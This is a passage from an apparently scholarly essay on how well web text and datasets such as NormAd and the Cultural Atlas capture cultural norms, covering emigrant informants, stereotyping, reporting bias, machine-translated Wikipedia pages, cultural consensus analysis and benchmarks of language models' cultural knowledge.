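The mark against *NormAd* needs explaining, because its norms come from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas rather than from Reddit, X or Wikipedia. The Cultural Atlas is a website based on interviews and checked by reviewers. At first glance, this is much better than scraping comments.

According to the Cultural Atlas's *About* page, SBS, an Australian public broadcaster, created the Atlas in 2016 with International Education Services and Multicultural NSW, a New South Wales government agency. They designed it to help Australians get along with migrants. Its descriptions of how people communicate use Australian habits for comparison. It aims to convey the environment that "a first-generation migrant is likely to be familiar with", and it gives particular attention to the groups that Australians are most likely to meet. If most migrants from a country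 belong to a religion that has few followers there, the country's profile may dwell on that religion.

*NormAd* describes the Cultural Atlas as resting on "extensive global community interviews". According to the Atlas's own *FAQ*, the team works with "predominantly Australian-based community members and researchers". Both could be true if "global" means that the interviewees came from all over the world. But a reader of *NormAd* would naturally assume that people were interviewed in their home countries, and most of the interviews seem to have taken place in Australia.

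The Cultural Atlas describes a sensible procedure in *Our Process*. A researcher reads the published sources and interviews members of the community, who also review the draft. Outside experts and then SBS check the result. The scale is modest, though. Mosaica, which publishes the Atlas, lists 76 cultural profiles of over 10,000 words each in its *2025 Product Catalogue* (2025) and thanks more than 200 people for giving interviews. If the number is close to 200, that is fewer than three people per culture.

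The choice of countries also reflects migration to Australia, since profiles appear in order of how many migrants from each country live there. The 2025 catalogue covers Malta, Mauritius and Samoa, but not Nigeria, Africa's most populous country.

None of this is a fault in the Atlas. A nurse in Melbourne who is about to meet her first Afghan patient needs to know what Afghans in Melbourne are likely to expect, and the Atlas warns her not to stereotype him. It also warns that people who have lived in Australia for decades "may have a different understanding" of their original society from those who live there now. The problem arises when someone uses the etiquette pages outside that setting and labels them with country names.

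*NormAd* checked its stories against the Atlas. Workers from the United States, Mexico and India judged whether the rule of thumb in each of 300 sampled stories followed from the Atlas's text and whether the story's label fitted. On average they endorsed 84.2% of what they checked. They didn't need to know anything about Cambodia, for example, to do this, and nobody asked them whether Cambodians follow the rules in the stories.

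A rule in *NormAd* could therefore come from a Cambodian in Sydney who left home in the 1980s. A researcher in Australia would write it up, a language model would turn it into a story, and a worker in Mexico might confirm that the story matched the rule. The rule could then pass from *NormAd* into *NORMCRAFT* and *CRISP* without the Atlas's warning about people who left decades ago.

Other datasets differ in how much they reveal about where their contributors live. *ScopeBench* surveyed native residents, but many projects ask for native speakers, who may be residents or emigrants.

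### What leaving does to people's values

Whether this matters depends partly on how emigrants compare with the people they left. Research on migrants' values supports a more complicated account than the popular idea that emigrants keep the customs of the year they emigrated while their home country changes.

Some differences between emigrants and those who stay exist before anyone leaves. Frédéric Docquier, Aysit Tansel and Riccardo Turati, in *Do Emigrants Self-Select Along Cultural Traits?* (2020), used opinion polls from the Middle East and North Africa to compare people who intended to move to a rich country with everyone else. Those who intended to move were less religious on average and, among some groups such as the young, held more egalitarian views of men and women. The researchers caution against overstating this, because the effect on either population's average values was limited.

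Migrants' values then change after they arrive. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, in *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (2012), compared the values of Muslim migrants in Western countries with those in their countries of origin and destination. On average, the migrants' values were roughly midway between the two. Some of the distance from their countries of origin may have existed before they left, as the later study suggests, but Norris and Inglehart concluded that migrants gradually absorb much of the culture around them.

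Some of a country's norms persist even in emigrants' children who never lived there. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli, in *Culture* (2009), studied American-born women with immigrant parents. In the 1970 census, these women tended to work more if women in their parents' country had worked more in 1950, and to have more children if women there had had more. Their families seem to have passed down expectations about women that were already twenty years old.

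A developer can't correct emigrants' accounts of their home society with a single adjustment. Emigrants may be more liberal than the people at home because of who leaves and what they learn abroad, or more traditional because they grew up with the rules of an earlier generation, and one family could easily include both kinds.

These studies also measure what migrants value and how they live, not what they know about the society they left. A woman who no longer believes that a bride should obey her mother-in-law can still describe exactly what would happen to a bride who didn't. Her account is more likely to be out of date than distorted by her change in beliefs, because she stopped seeing what her neighbours do when she left. Weekly calls to her sister would help, but her sister might be telling her what a daughter abroad ought to hear.

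### No insider speaks for everyone

Kirin Narayan's *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?* (1993) gives developers good reason to hesitate before replacing emigrants with residents. Narayan, an anthropologist, grew up in Bombay with an Indian father and an American mother, trained in the United States and did fieldwork in India. Colleagues tended to class anthropologists like her as "native" and to assume that they wrote about their own people from the inside.

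Narayan argues against any fixed line between native and non-native anthropologists. Everyone belongs to several groups, and which of them matters depends on the situation. Education, class, gender or how long two people have known each other can matter more than birthplace. She proposes describing each anthropologist by their "shifting identifications" with the people they study. Srinivas, who was born in the region he studied but still found the shepherds behind his house foreign, fits this description well.

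Her argument also applies to the people who annotate datasets. AlKhamissi and colleagues similarly write that an annotator's choices reflect that person's own relationship to a tradition, not the whole of a culture or religion. If the Atlas's team had interviewed three people in Phnom Penh instead of three in Sydney, they would have had more recent accounts, but still only three, probably from educated city-dwellers comfortable talking to researchers.

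Emigrants may even notice things that residents miss. People seldom write down what everyone around them already knows, which was the main problem with the first premise, but emigrants live among people who don't know it. Imagine a Taiwanese woman in Melbourne whose colleagues give her a clock as a leaving present. She may never have thought about the rule against giving clocks until then. Had she stayed in Taipei, she might never have received one, and she would have had nothing to post. The hashtags that *CultureBank* searched for, including #cultureshock, are full of such moments, so they are a better place to look for unspoken rules than their bias towards the surprising might suggest.

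Emigrants can also say things that would be dangerous or shameful to say at home. A man who has left a country where homosexuality is a crime can describe how gay men there recognise one another and what their families pretend not to know. A resident who posted the same description would be taking a serious risk, even under a false name, so emigrants may be the only people writing about such subjects.

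Emigrants have their own reasons to slant their accounts. Someone who fled may dwell on the cruelty that made him flee, and someone who is homesick may leave it out. Either may be writing for foreigners and explain things in terms they will accept. Residents may slant their accounts too, because their neighbours can read what they post.

By Narayan's argument, some accounts are still better than others, but this depends on what the writer was in a position to know rather than on whether she is an insider. A woman who left Lahore in 1985 is a poor source on how couples there meet today, but possibly an excellent one on how her family arranged her cousin's wedding in 1984. To use her account properly, a developer would need to know when she left, how often she goes back and which part of the city she grew up in, which she would probably have been happy to tell them.

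## How online portrayals turn into stereotypes

A woman who left Lahore in 1985 could describe her cousin's wedding in detail. If a program dropped the year, the city and the cousin from her account, it would be left with "In Pakistan, parents arrange their children's marriages." Many Pakistani parents do, but the general statement is close to a stereotype.

A *stereotype* is a claim about a group that exaggerates how common, distinctive or fixed a trait is. Someone who reads only one sentence about a woman's account of arranged marriage in Pakistan could easily think that nearly every family there arranges marriages, that families elsewhere don't, or that the custom never changes, even if the account itself suggests none of this.

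A norm statement can be true of many people and still be stereotypical. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, asked people from India to rate the rule "It is commendable to marry within your own religion". The raters largely agreed that it was a norm but also judged it highly stereotypical. Most Indians may well approve of such marriages, but the rule leaves out the people who marry across religions and the families who accept it.

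A true statement about one country can also mislead by leaving out others where the same is true. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 65% in the next expect guests to take off their shoes. If travel pages mention the rule only for the first country, readers will think the custom is peculiar to it.

### Outsiders writing for outsiders

A travel writer explaining Japan to Canadians has good reason to leave out whatever Canadians also do. Each remaining detail may be accurate, but a reader with no other source will picture Japan as entirely different from Canada. CultureBank and CANDLE also deliberately favoured whatever set a group apart.

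The intended reader also affects which facts seem relevant. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) gives the invented example of an eleven-year-old Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models. The system suggests Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator whom Romanians overthrew in 1989, because he played a significant role in the country's history. That would be a reasonable answer to a foreigner who asked for important Romanians.

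When a dataset uses outsiders' categories, it can even record customs that don't exist. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet et al., 2026) criticises an existing benchmark for asking what the main Thanksgiving dish is in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. If an annotator had named a dish anyway, the dataset would have included a false norm.

### The unusual and the ordinary

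In 2013 the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described *reporting bias*, people's tendency to write about things in proportions that don't match how often they happen. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats one of their examples, that news stories mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that people share a great deal of knowledge, and considerate speakers don't waste listeners' time by repeating it.

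The bias affects even how texts describe the colour of fruit. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) points out that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found more generally that texts mention a colour less often for objects that have one typical colour than for objects that come in several.

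With norms, what counts as unusual depends on who is writing. In a town where people take their shoes off indoors, a resident is most likely to post about the plumber who didn't, which makes breaches look more common than they are. A visitor is more likely to post about the rule itself, which makes the town look stranger than it is. Mixing the two kinds of post wouldn't cancel the errors, because neither writer mentions the many rules that both of them follow at home.

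Language models can partly correct for reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi* found that the largest models of 2022 judged the typical colours of objects better than smaller ones did, so they weren't just repeating the most frequent phrase. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, suggests that colour is an easy case because it looks similar across objects. A model can learn "black" from black shoes and apply it to a black horse. These models still do poorly on "before", because "before a game" and "before an exam" look completely different and people seldom write such phrases in captions.

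Many norms are probably closer to the second case. Knowing how people show respect to an uncle at a funeral doesn't reveal much about how they treat him during a card game. A dataset builder who only counts statements would do worse than either kind of model and wrongly conclude that bananas are green.

### One description, many pages

Five people repeating one guidebook would have met CultureBank's minimum of five records, but three residents describing what they had each seen would not.

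A formula from survey statistics shows how much repetition can matter. If *n* reports of equal quality have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand pages are worth about two. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten. Nobody knows the right value of *ρ* for pages about Taiwanese presents, but past a certain point, collecting more pages adds almost nothing unless the new ones come from people who haven't read the old ones.

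Other languages are one place to look for such people. In *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, Taylor (2026) examined citations to more than 5.4 million research articles. The non-English editions cited 2.3 million publications that the English edition didn't, so their pages can't all be translations of English ones. This is only indirect evidence about norms, since two editors can cite different articles and still repeat the same cliché.

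### How one trait comes to stand for a society

Scholars also copy from one another. In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said argued that European writers, academics and officials had built a picture of "the Orient" as sensual, irrational and unchanging, largely by relying on earlier European books. In his view, the picture helped justify colonial rule, which in turn gave the picture authority. One of his examples is the novelist Gustave Flaubert, who met the Egyptian dancer Kuchuk Hanem in 1850 and wrote about her. She left no account of her own, and Said argued that Flaubert's account of this one woman helped shape what Europeans thought "Oriental women" were like.

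Critics replied that Said had also oversimplified Europe. The Syrian philosopher Sadiq Jalal al-Azm accused him of giving "the West" a fixed character, and the historian Robert Irwin objected that Said had neglected German scholars, who led much of the field in the nineteenth century even though Germany had no empire in the Middle East. The German case is a problem for the claim that empire explains the scholarship, but less so for the claim that writers copy older descriptions, because a travel blogger can repeat one without any imperial motive.

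In "Putting Hierarchy in Its Place" (1988), the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai similarly criticized his fellow anthropologists for letting caste hierarchy stand for India, above all in Louis Dumont's *Homo Hierarchicus* (1966). He called this "metonymic freezing", in which one part of people's lives comes to represent the whole. This can then sustain itself, because researchers interested in hierarchy go to India and return with more evidence of it, while those with other interests go elsewhere.

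Dumont's defenders can answer that he was describing the values by which Hindu society ranked people, not everything that Indians did. Caste mattered enormously to Ramanma, who had to squat before his master, and an account of his village that left it out to avoid a cliché would have been much worse than one that dwelt on it. But the finding that caste rank affected who could use the main street describes one village at a particular time, while "Indians are hierarchical" is a stereotype, and someone who has read only the stereotype would not think to ask what else went on in the village.

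### Recent measurements

Three recent studies tested language models for stereotypes or gaps in cultural knowledge. They are weaker evidence about web pages, because a model's answers also depend on later training and on how the request is worded.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict how 1,000 people had answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model predicted the answers once with no information about the person, once with a short profile giving attributes such as age, education, occupation and continent, and once after reading a simulated conversation in which someone with that profile asked for advice about careers or investments.

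The researchers measured accuracy as the average correlation between a model's answers and the person's own. They also measured what they call homogenisation, which is how often the model's answers were closer to the middle of the person's group than the person's own answers were. Another real member of the group would be closer to the middle than that person about half the time, so they used 50% as the human baseline.

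| Model | Accuracy without profile | Accuracy with profile | Homogenisation with profile | Homogenisation with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models improved by replacing each person with a typical member of their group, which should worry anyone who hopes to use models in place of survey respondents.

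The 50% baseline makes the homogenisation scores look worse than they are. If you know only that a woman is 45, middle-class and has a degree, your best guess about her opinions is near the middle for such people. A forecaster who always guessed the middle would score close to 100% on homogenisation without exaggerating anything. Two other results are better evidence of stereotyping. In five models, the differences between groups were larger than in the real survey, which fits the definition of a stereotype. The profile also made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate while still pulling most people towards the middle. But the profiles didn't name a country, so the study is about demographic groups more than cultures.

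Liu and colleagues used film plots because people may answer a survey one way and behave another. They took 80 plots from English Wikipedia, 20 each for films from China, India, Iran and the United States. People from each country wrote rules of thumb suggested by the plots, as did GPT-4o. Other people from the same countries then rated the rules. The model's rules were about as accurate as the human ones, except for a small gap on China, but they were more generic and less stereotyped.

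The procedure may partly explain that last result. Before writing, the annotators answered questions about images such as flags, historical sites and festivals, and they were instructed to avoid overly generic statements. Those recruited online also lived in English-speaking countries. Across all the rules, ratings for being culture-specific and for being stereotypical had a correlation of 0.46, so a developer who asks for distinctive norms should expect more stereotypes.

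The model did worse when Liu and colleagues reversed the task. When asked to rate "It is bad to work all of the time" as a Chinese person would, it mostly predicted disagreement, but Chinese annotators moderately agreed. The researchers had chosen rules likely to reveal stereotypes, so this result shows that the model can produce them, but not how often. They also didn't ask the same model survey questions, so the study can't show how much difference the film plots made.

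Uzor and colleagues built their benchmark from sources in the Igbo community of Nigeria, not the web. It has 296 questions in English and Igbo, such as what it means when a kola nut breaks into five parts. Eight models, all now old, answered the questions as multiple choice. A native-speaking linguist also graded their free-form explanations on 59 of the questions. On those 59, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%.

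Some wrong options were probably easy to eliminate. For a proverb about sharing first with the extended family and then within the household, one wrong option was that each person must get an equal portion "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Only one person graded the explanations, and that grader gave each answer the same mark for accuracy as for richness, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

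Most of the mistakes were inventions rather than stereotypes. The grader classed 93% of the English answers as mainly invented, and far fewer as relying on Western assumptions. The models couldn't use a search engine, so the test doesn't show whether web pages about the Igbo are wrong, missing or unread.

### Machine-written pages as evidence

If someone posted a machine-written page with an invented meaning for a kola nut, that meaning could become evidence, because the page would pass a traceability check like CultureBank's.

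According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, people who didn't speak Greenlandic filled much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia using machine translation, and many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. Wikipedia can be one of the main sources of training text for a language with so little text online. A model trained on these pages would translate badly and produce more of them.

On September 12, 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one. It explained, in a statement reproduced in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, out of roughly 60,000 speakers. The only active administrator had been deleting nonsense. The committee decided to move any remaining content to the Incubator, where volunteers prepare new editions.

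Other small editions have the same problem. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Since October 2026, every language edition has warned editors who paste in text that carries a chatbot's hidden metadata, but output from an ordinary translation tool probably wouldn't trigger the warning.

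The Greenlandic pages were mostly written in poor Greenlandic, and nobody has shown that they spread false norms. The danger is different in a large language, where machine-written pages will be fluent. Suppose 70 of 100 pages about marriage in some country mention arranged matches. A model asked to write typical pages might mention them in 95 of 100. If people post all 100 of those pages, the share rises from 70% to 82.5%, and the custom will seem to be growing more common to a developer who counts pages, even though families haven't changed what they do.

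### When a rough generalisation helps

Someone arriving in a new country can't interview every host, and a crude rule may save her from a bad mistake. Suppose one host in five in Taipei would be upset to be given a clock. A visitor who can buy tea for the same price should buy tea, even though most hosts wouldn't mind the clock. Caution makes sense when the chance of offence, multiplied by its severity, outweighs the trouble of being careful.

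This is a good argument for warnings but a weaker one for stereotypes. The visitor only needs to know that some people mind being given a clock, which is true. If she heard instead that "Taiwanese people are superstitious about clocks", she would choose the same present but think less of her hosts.

Zhong and colleagues' results give the defence some support. GPT-5.1 predicted people's values better from a profile (0.613) than from a conversation about careers (0.539) or investments (0.574). But those conversations weren't about values, whereas a newcomer can ask her host about them directly.

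A generalisation does most harm when someone uses it to make a decision about a person who has no chance to correct it. A matchmaking service in India might assume that a user wants a partner of her own religion and never show her anyone else. Liu and colleagues mention young Chinese workers who object to the "996" schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week). A manager who trusted a model's prediction that Chinese people don't mind constant work could schedule his staff to work Saturdays without asking them.

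## When online text is good evidence, and how to test it

Most of the problems described so far arise when someone uses web text to learn about life offline, such as in a village or an office. But some communities exist mainly online. Programmers who maintain free software together may never meet, and they work out who deserves credit, or how to turn down a stranger's code, in message threads that anyone can download. Those threads record members following norms, breaking them and reacting to one another.

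### Communities that exist online

Nardi (2015) observed that people now work, study, fall in love and bring up children through digital technology. Coleman (2010), in *Ethnographic Approaches to Digital Media*, reviewed fieldwork on groups that couldn't exist without this technology, such as hackers and gamers. Wikipedia and some open-source projects have such elaborate procedures that Coleman compares them to guilds and even bureaucracies.

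Such online places are as real as a village. In *The Digital and the Human*, Miller and Horst (2012) propose six principles for digital anthropology, the study of how people live with digital technology. One is that the rise of the digital has left humanity "not one iota more mediated". Face-to-face talk is also mediated, by conventions about what to say and to whom.

In *Rethinking digital anthropology*, Boellstorff describes his fieldwork in Second Life, a virtual world where people build houses and meet as animated figures called avatars. In July 2004 he introduced himself as a neighbour to three residents near his virtual house. One of them, Karen, immediately apologised for the mayhem her friends were causing, and Robert said he hoped it hadn't been a problem, though Boellstorff hadn't noticed anything. Later Timothy mentioned a tower going up behind his house and said he hoped it wouldn't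 block his view. Karen replied that someone had ruined her view in another region after saying he wouldn't.

Karen's apology suggests she expected neighbours to mind a commotion, and her complaint suggests she expected them to leave her view alone. Nobody had stated a rule, and Boellstorff hadn't asked for one. His research proposal hadn't mentioned views, which later became central to his conclusions. A survey with questions fixed in advance would probably have missed them.

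Text that people write for one another also avoids some of the pressures of an interview. Boellstorff thinks that if he had asked an avatar how people learn in Second Life, he would have got a formal answer about conventional kinds of learning. Instead he watched residents teach one another to put on virtual ice skates, which one newcomer was wearing on her head, still in their box.

People can also follow a rule without being able to state it. Boellstorff points out that English speakers say "inconceivable" but "impossible", because the *n* changes to *m* before a *p*, and that few of them could explain this in an interview. He uses the example to show the limits of interviews, but it also supports using text. A program could find the pattern in any large collection of English, even if no page explained the rule. It might also find how students in some country address a professor by email.

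Dated archives also let a developer study change by comparing replies on a forum to the same kind of question in 2012 and in 2026, whereas an interviewee would have to remember what she thought fourteen years ago. The comparison can still mislead if different people have joined the forum or moderators have deleted the rudest old replies. Following the same accounts over time would help with the first problem but not the second.

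Some norms limit what people put online. Coleman describes indigenous groups that restrict who may see sacred knowledge, or who may see certain material after a person has died. A search will find less when a group follows such rules more closely.

### Describing a norm and applying one

Text that applies a norm, such as "Who brings a clock to a wedding?" posted under a friend's photographs, is usually better evidence that people live by the norm than text that describes it, such as "People in Taiwan don't give clocks." Whoever posted the question was reacting to a particular person, who may answer back. However, text that applies a norm comes in several forms, which have different weaknesses.

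Someone who gives advice has to think about a particular occasion, and other readers can correct him. But he loses nothing by being too cautious. If a traveller asks whether she can give her host a clock, he can safely reply "bring tea" even if he thinks most hosts wouldn't mind the clock.

A complaint shows what the writer expected, but it gives only one side, and it can be hard to tell which rule the offender broke. Karen may have been upset that her neighbour had blocked her view or that he had broken his word. Timothy's worry suggests that views mattered even without a promise, but two remarks are very little evidence. An apology is often stronger evidence than a complaint because the writer is admitting their own fault.

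A rebuke is an attempt to enforce a norm. If other members support the rebuke and the offender gives way, a reader can see both the expectation and the penalty. If other members tell the person complaining to mind his own business, the reader learns where the norm stops. The replies matter as much as the rebuke, so a developer needs the whole thread.

*Social Chemistry 101*, a dataset that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues released in 2020, is an early example of research that started from such text. It has about 104,000 one-line situations, many from Reddit forums where people confess to something or ask strangers to judge a quarrel, and some from an advice column. Crowdworkers wrote about 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations, such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5am", and labelled the rules for things like legality and social pressure.

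The crowdworkers therefore supplied the norms for situations taken from the web. Reddit users had already argued about many of these quarrels, sometimes at length, but the dataset left their arguments out. It records what the largely American workers thought when they read a single line. That was a reasonable way to teach a 2020 language model about everyday judgements, but it turned text in which people applied norms to particular cases into general statements.

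### What carries over to life offline

Boellstorff argues that online and offline life affect each other constantly but are not merging. For example, a person can be on Facebook without being in Trinidad, or vice versa. By this argument, a rule against blocking people's views in Second Life is a lived norm there, but it is not evidence of whether Karen's neighbours at home care about her view.

Two studies in Coleman's review suggest how much the connection between what people write and how they live can vary. Young Giriama people, in coastal Kenya, used text messages to create fantasy personas who weren't bound by local customs. A developer who collected their messages would get a poor idea of how they spoke to their elders, many of whom associated the phones with witchcraft. In Nigeria, by contrast, the ethnographer Daniel Smith found that the stories in scam emails, though false, closely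 reflected how corruption worked there.

Online advice about an offline event is probably the most reliable evidence of offline norms when the adviser knows the people involved, or when the person who asked comes back to report what happened. A complaint about a real dinner is decent evidence that at least one guest minded something, but weak evidence of how many people would have. Rebukes are the least reliable guide to offline behavior, because scolding a stranger online carries little risk, while a tenant who scolded his landlord at a tea stall might lose his land. Counting online rebukes would therefore exaggerate how often people speak up in person, even if it correctly identified what they disapprove of.

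Coleman also warns against assuming that digital experience is the same everywhere. A developer who found that the norms on Danish forums closely matched those at Danish dinner parties would have to do a similar check in Kenya before relying on forums there.

Boellstorff would object to relying on text alone. He thinks that neither analyzing online text nor interviewing people amounts to ethnography without participant observation, and he groups the two as methods in which people look back on what they do or speculate about the future. That description fits a blog post about wedding customs better than Karen's complaint, which would have read the same in a chat log whether or not an anthropologist was present.

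But being there gave him context that a log of the public chat would have lacked. At a virtual ice rink, a resident named Becca invited him to slow dance "for science", then switched to a private message to make a mildly risqué joke. Her sense of propriety made her tell it privately, and the exchange taught him to notice which channel people used as well as what they said.

### Finding the answers without an answer key

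To check web text against a community's norms, a developer needs to know what its members would say, and they may disagree. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares the problem to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the answers of people who know the subject. Cultural consensus analysis comes from Romney and colleagues, whose formula for true-or-false questions also works for questions with more options.

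Suppose each question has *L* possible answers. Informant *i* knows a share *D*ᵢ of them and guesses at random on the rest, and informant *j* knows a share *D*ⱼ. They both know the answer to a share *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ of the questions, and they always agree on those. On every other question at least one of them is guessing, so they agree with a probability of 1/*L*. The total share of questions on which they agree, *M*, should therefore be

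*M* = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*.

Rearranging this gives

(*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1) = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ.

The left-hand side is the agreement between two informants, corrected for lucky guesses. One pair of informants gives only the product of their knowledge levels, but three informants form three pairs, which is enough to calculate each person's level.

Suppose three women in Taipei separately answer 200 four-option questions about presents. The first and second agree on 134 questions, the first and third on 122, and the second and third on 113.

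| Pair | Observed agreement (*M*) | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| First and third | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Second and third | 0.565 | 0.42 |

The researcher can work out how much each woman knows without knowing any of the correct answers. Multiplying the first two corrected figures and dividing by the third gives the square of the share of answers the first woman knows: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. She therefore knows 0.8 of the answers, the second woman knows 0.56/0.8 = 0.7, and the third knows 0.48/0.8 = 0.6.

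The model then estimates the answers. Suppose the first woman, who is the best informed, says that tea is the best present for a new neighbour, and the other two say fruit. If all four options were equally likely beforehand, the model gives fruit a probability of about 79%, because the other two women also know a good deal. If each of those two had known only a tenth of the answers, the model would have given tea a higher probability than fruit.

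Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Its estimates of how much each student knew correlated at 0.93 with their real scores, and it recovered every answer but one. It missed the question about the star of *Spartacus* because most of the students wrongly believed he was named Burton, and the method cannot distinguish a shared mistake from shared knowledge. This matters less for norms than for facts, since a shared belief about what the neighbours expect is part of what makes a norm.

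The method needs few people. Nine informants who know 70% of the answers on average would have at least a 95% chance of settling any given true-or-false question correctly, at a confidence level of 99%. But that calculation assumes they all belong to one culture and answer independently.

### Testing for a single shared culture

If everyone draws on the same set of answers, one number for each person should explain nearly all the agreement between pairs. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns, or factors, in a table of agreements. The first factor should be several times as large as the second, and everyone should have a positive score on it. A negative score means someone tends to disagree with the others, which the model doesn't allow for.

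Susan Weller, one of its authors, had asked people in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. The 24 informants who sorted the diseases into contagious and not contagious passed the test easily, with the first factor explaining 69% of the variation and the second only 8%. The 23 informants who sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicines failed it. The first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. The other 12 failed even when the researchers analysed them separately. All 24 informants in the first task had called measles contagious, but in the second task 13 put it in the group that didn't need cold medicine and 10 put it in the group that did.

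A web page could therefore correctly report that people in the town distinguish hot medicines from cold ones. But if the page also listed which kind each disease needed, the list would probably be one person's opinion. A developer who took a majority vote would still get an answer for every disease, and wouldn't learn from the answers alone that the town had no shared view.

Passing the test still doesn't show that people follow a norm. If the test is failed, people may disagree because two groups have different norms, because there is no norm at all, or because the questions are badly written, and the result doesn't show which.

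### Why copied pages break the test

Web pages are plentiful, but treating them as informants can mislead when several copy the same source. Suppose three travel sites copy a guidebook that covers half of a city's customs, so its *D* is 0.5. Two residents with a *D* of 0.8 each write their own pages. After correction, agreement is 1.00 between the copies, 0.64 between the residents, and 0.40 between each copy and each resident.

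The values of *D* that best fit these figures are about 0.98 for each copy and 0.47 for each resident. This makes the guidebook look like a near-perfect source and the residents look worse informed than they are. The test for a single culture wouldn't catch the mistake, because all five pages have positive scores and the first factor is about seven times as large as the second.

The developer could easily remove exact copies, but paraphrases and machine-written pages are harder to find. Web pages also mention only the customs their writers chose to discuss, whereas Weller's informants all classified the same diseases. The model is therefore more useful for building an answer key from new interviews, and the developer can then compare web text with that key.

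### Language models as informants

In *Carefully Considering Culture* (August 2026), Pothugunta and Lalor applied the cultural consensus model to ten language models. They used 146 questions in 12 domains from the World Values Survey and ten countries, five with little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five with more (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). They prompted each language model to answer as someone from each country would, using six wordings of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

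The researchers estimated typical answers separately for people and models, then measured how often the two matched after rounding. They also compared how much of the variation the first factor explained in each group. A larger share for the models means that they agreed with one another more closely than people did.

| Domain | Matching answers, less diverse countries | Matching answers, more diverse countries | Difference in agreement, less diverse countries | Difference in agreement, more diverse countries |
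|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.121 | +0.228 |
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.176 | +0.167 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.150 | +0.202 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.305 | −0.031 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually gave the typical human answer, but their answers varied less than people's did. On science, they agreed with one another more than people did, but mostly on answers that differed from people's. On happiness, they didn't match people's answers well and agreed with one another less than people did, especially in the less diverse countries.

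Comparing agreement as well as answers is a good idea, but these results deserve caution. The sixty sets of answers come from only ten models, so they aren't independent. When one model gives the same answer to six wordings, the agreement is mostly repetition, and half the models belong to one family, Qwen. Some of the extra agreement may therefore have the same cause as the agreement between copied travel sites. The models are also old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current one would do.

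Some of the questions don't suit the method. Under happiness, the survey asks how often people's families have gone without food, medicine or a safe shelter in the past year. People answer from their own experience, so there's no shared answer for a well-informed member of the culture to know. An exact match is also harder to achieve on the science questions than on the corruption questions, because the science questions have ten possible answers and the corruption questions have four.

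Pothugunta and Lalor also analyzed people and models together to estimate how well each knew the shared answers, and some models scored higher than the average person in certain domains. They warn that a higher score means a model is closer to the majority's pattern, not that it knows the culture better. Their formula also drops minus signs, so someone who consistently disagreed with the majority could appear to know its answers well. In Weller's study of hot and cold medicines, dropping the signs would have hidden the 11 negative scores that exposed the problem.

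### Tests built from the same web

A benchmark built from web pages can't test a model on norms that people haven't written about online. Suppose a city has 100 norms and people have written about 60 of them online. A model correctly identifies 54 of those 60, and 4 of the other 40. It would score 90% on a benchmark that covers all 60 norms from the web, but only 58% on the city's full set. The developer could collect ten times as many web pages about those 60 norms without learning that the other 40 exist.

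Having people check the answers, as they did for the reference norms in NORMCRAFT's evaluation, can remove mistakes but doesn't add the missing norms.

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that many cultural tests barely separate one model from another, because all the models learned from the same web. They hired nine Portuguese undergraduates to write questions that anyone raised and educated in Portugal should be able to answer. The questions don't mention the country, so a model asked in what year the republican revolution took place has to infer which revolution is meant. The finished test has 327 questions. For comparison, the researchers translated and adapted 232 questions from BLEnD, an existing benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge.

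They then compared a Llama model with Gervásio, a version of it fine-tuned for European Portuguese:

| Test | Llama 70B | Gervásio 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted BLEnD questions | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Students' questions | 25.7% | 39.8% |
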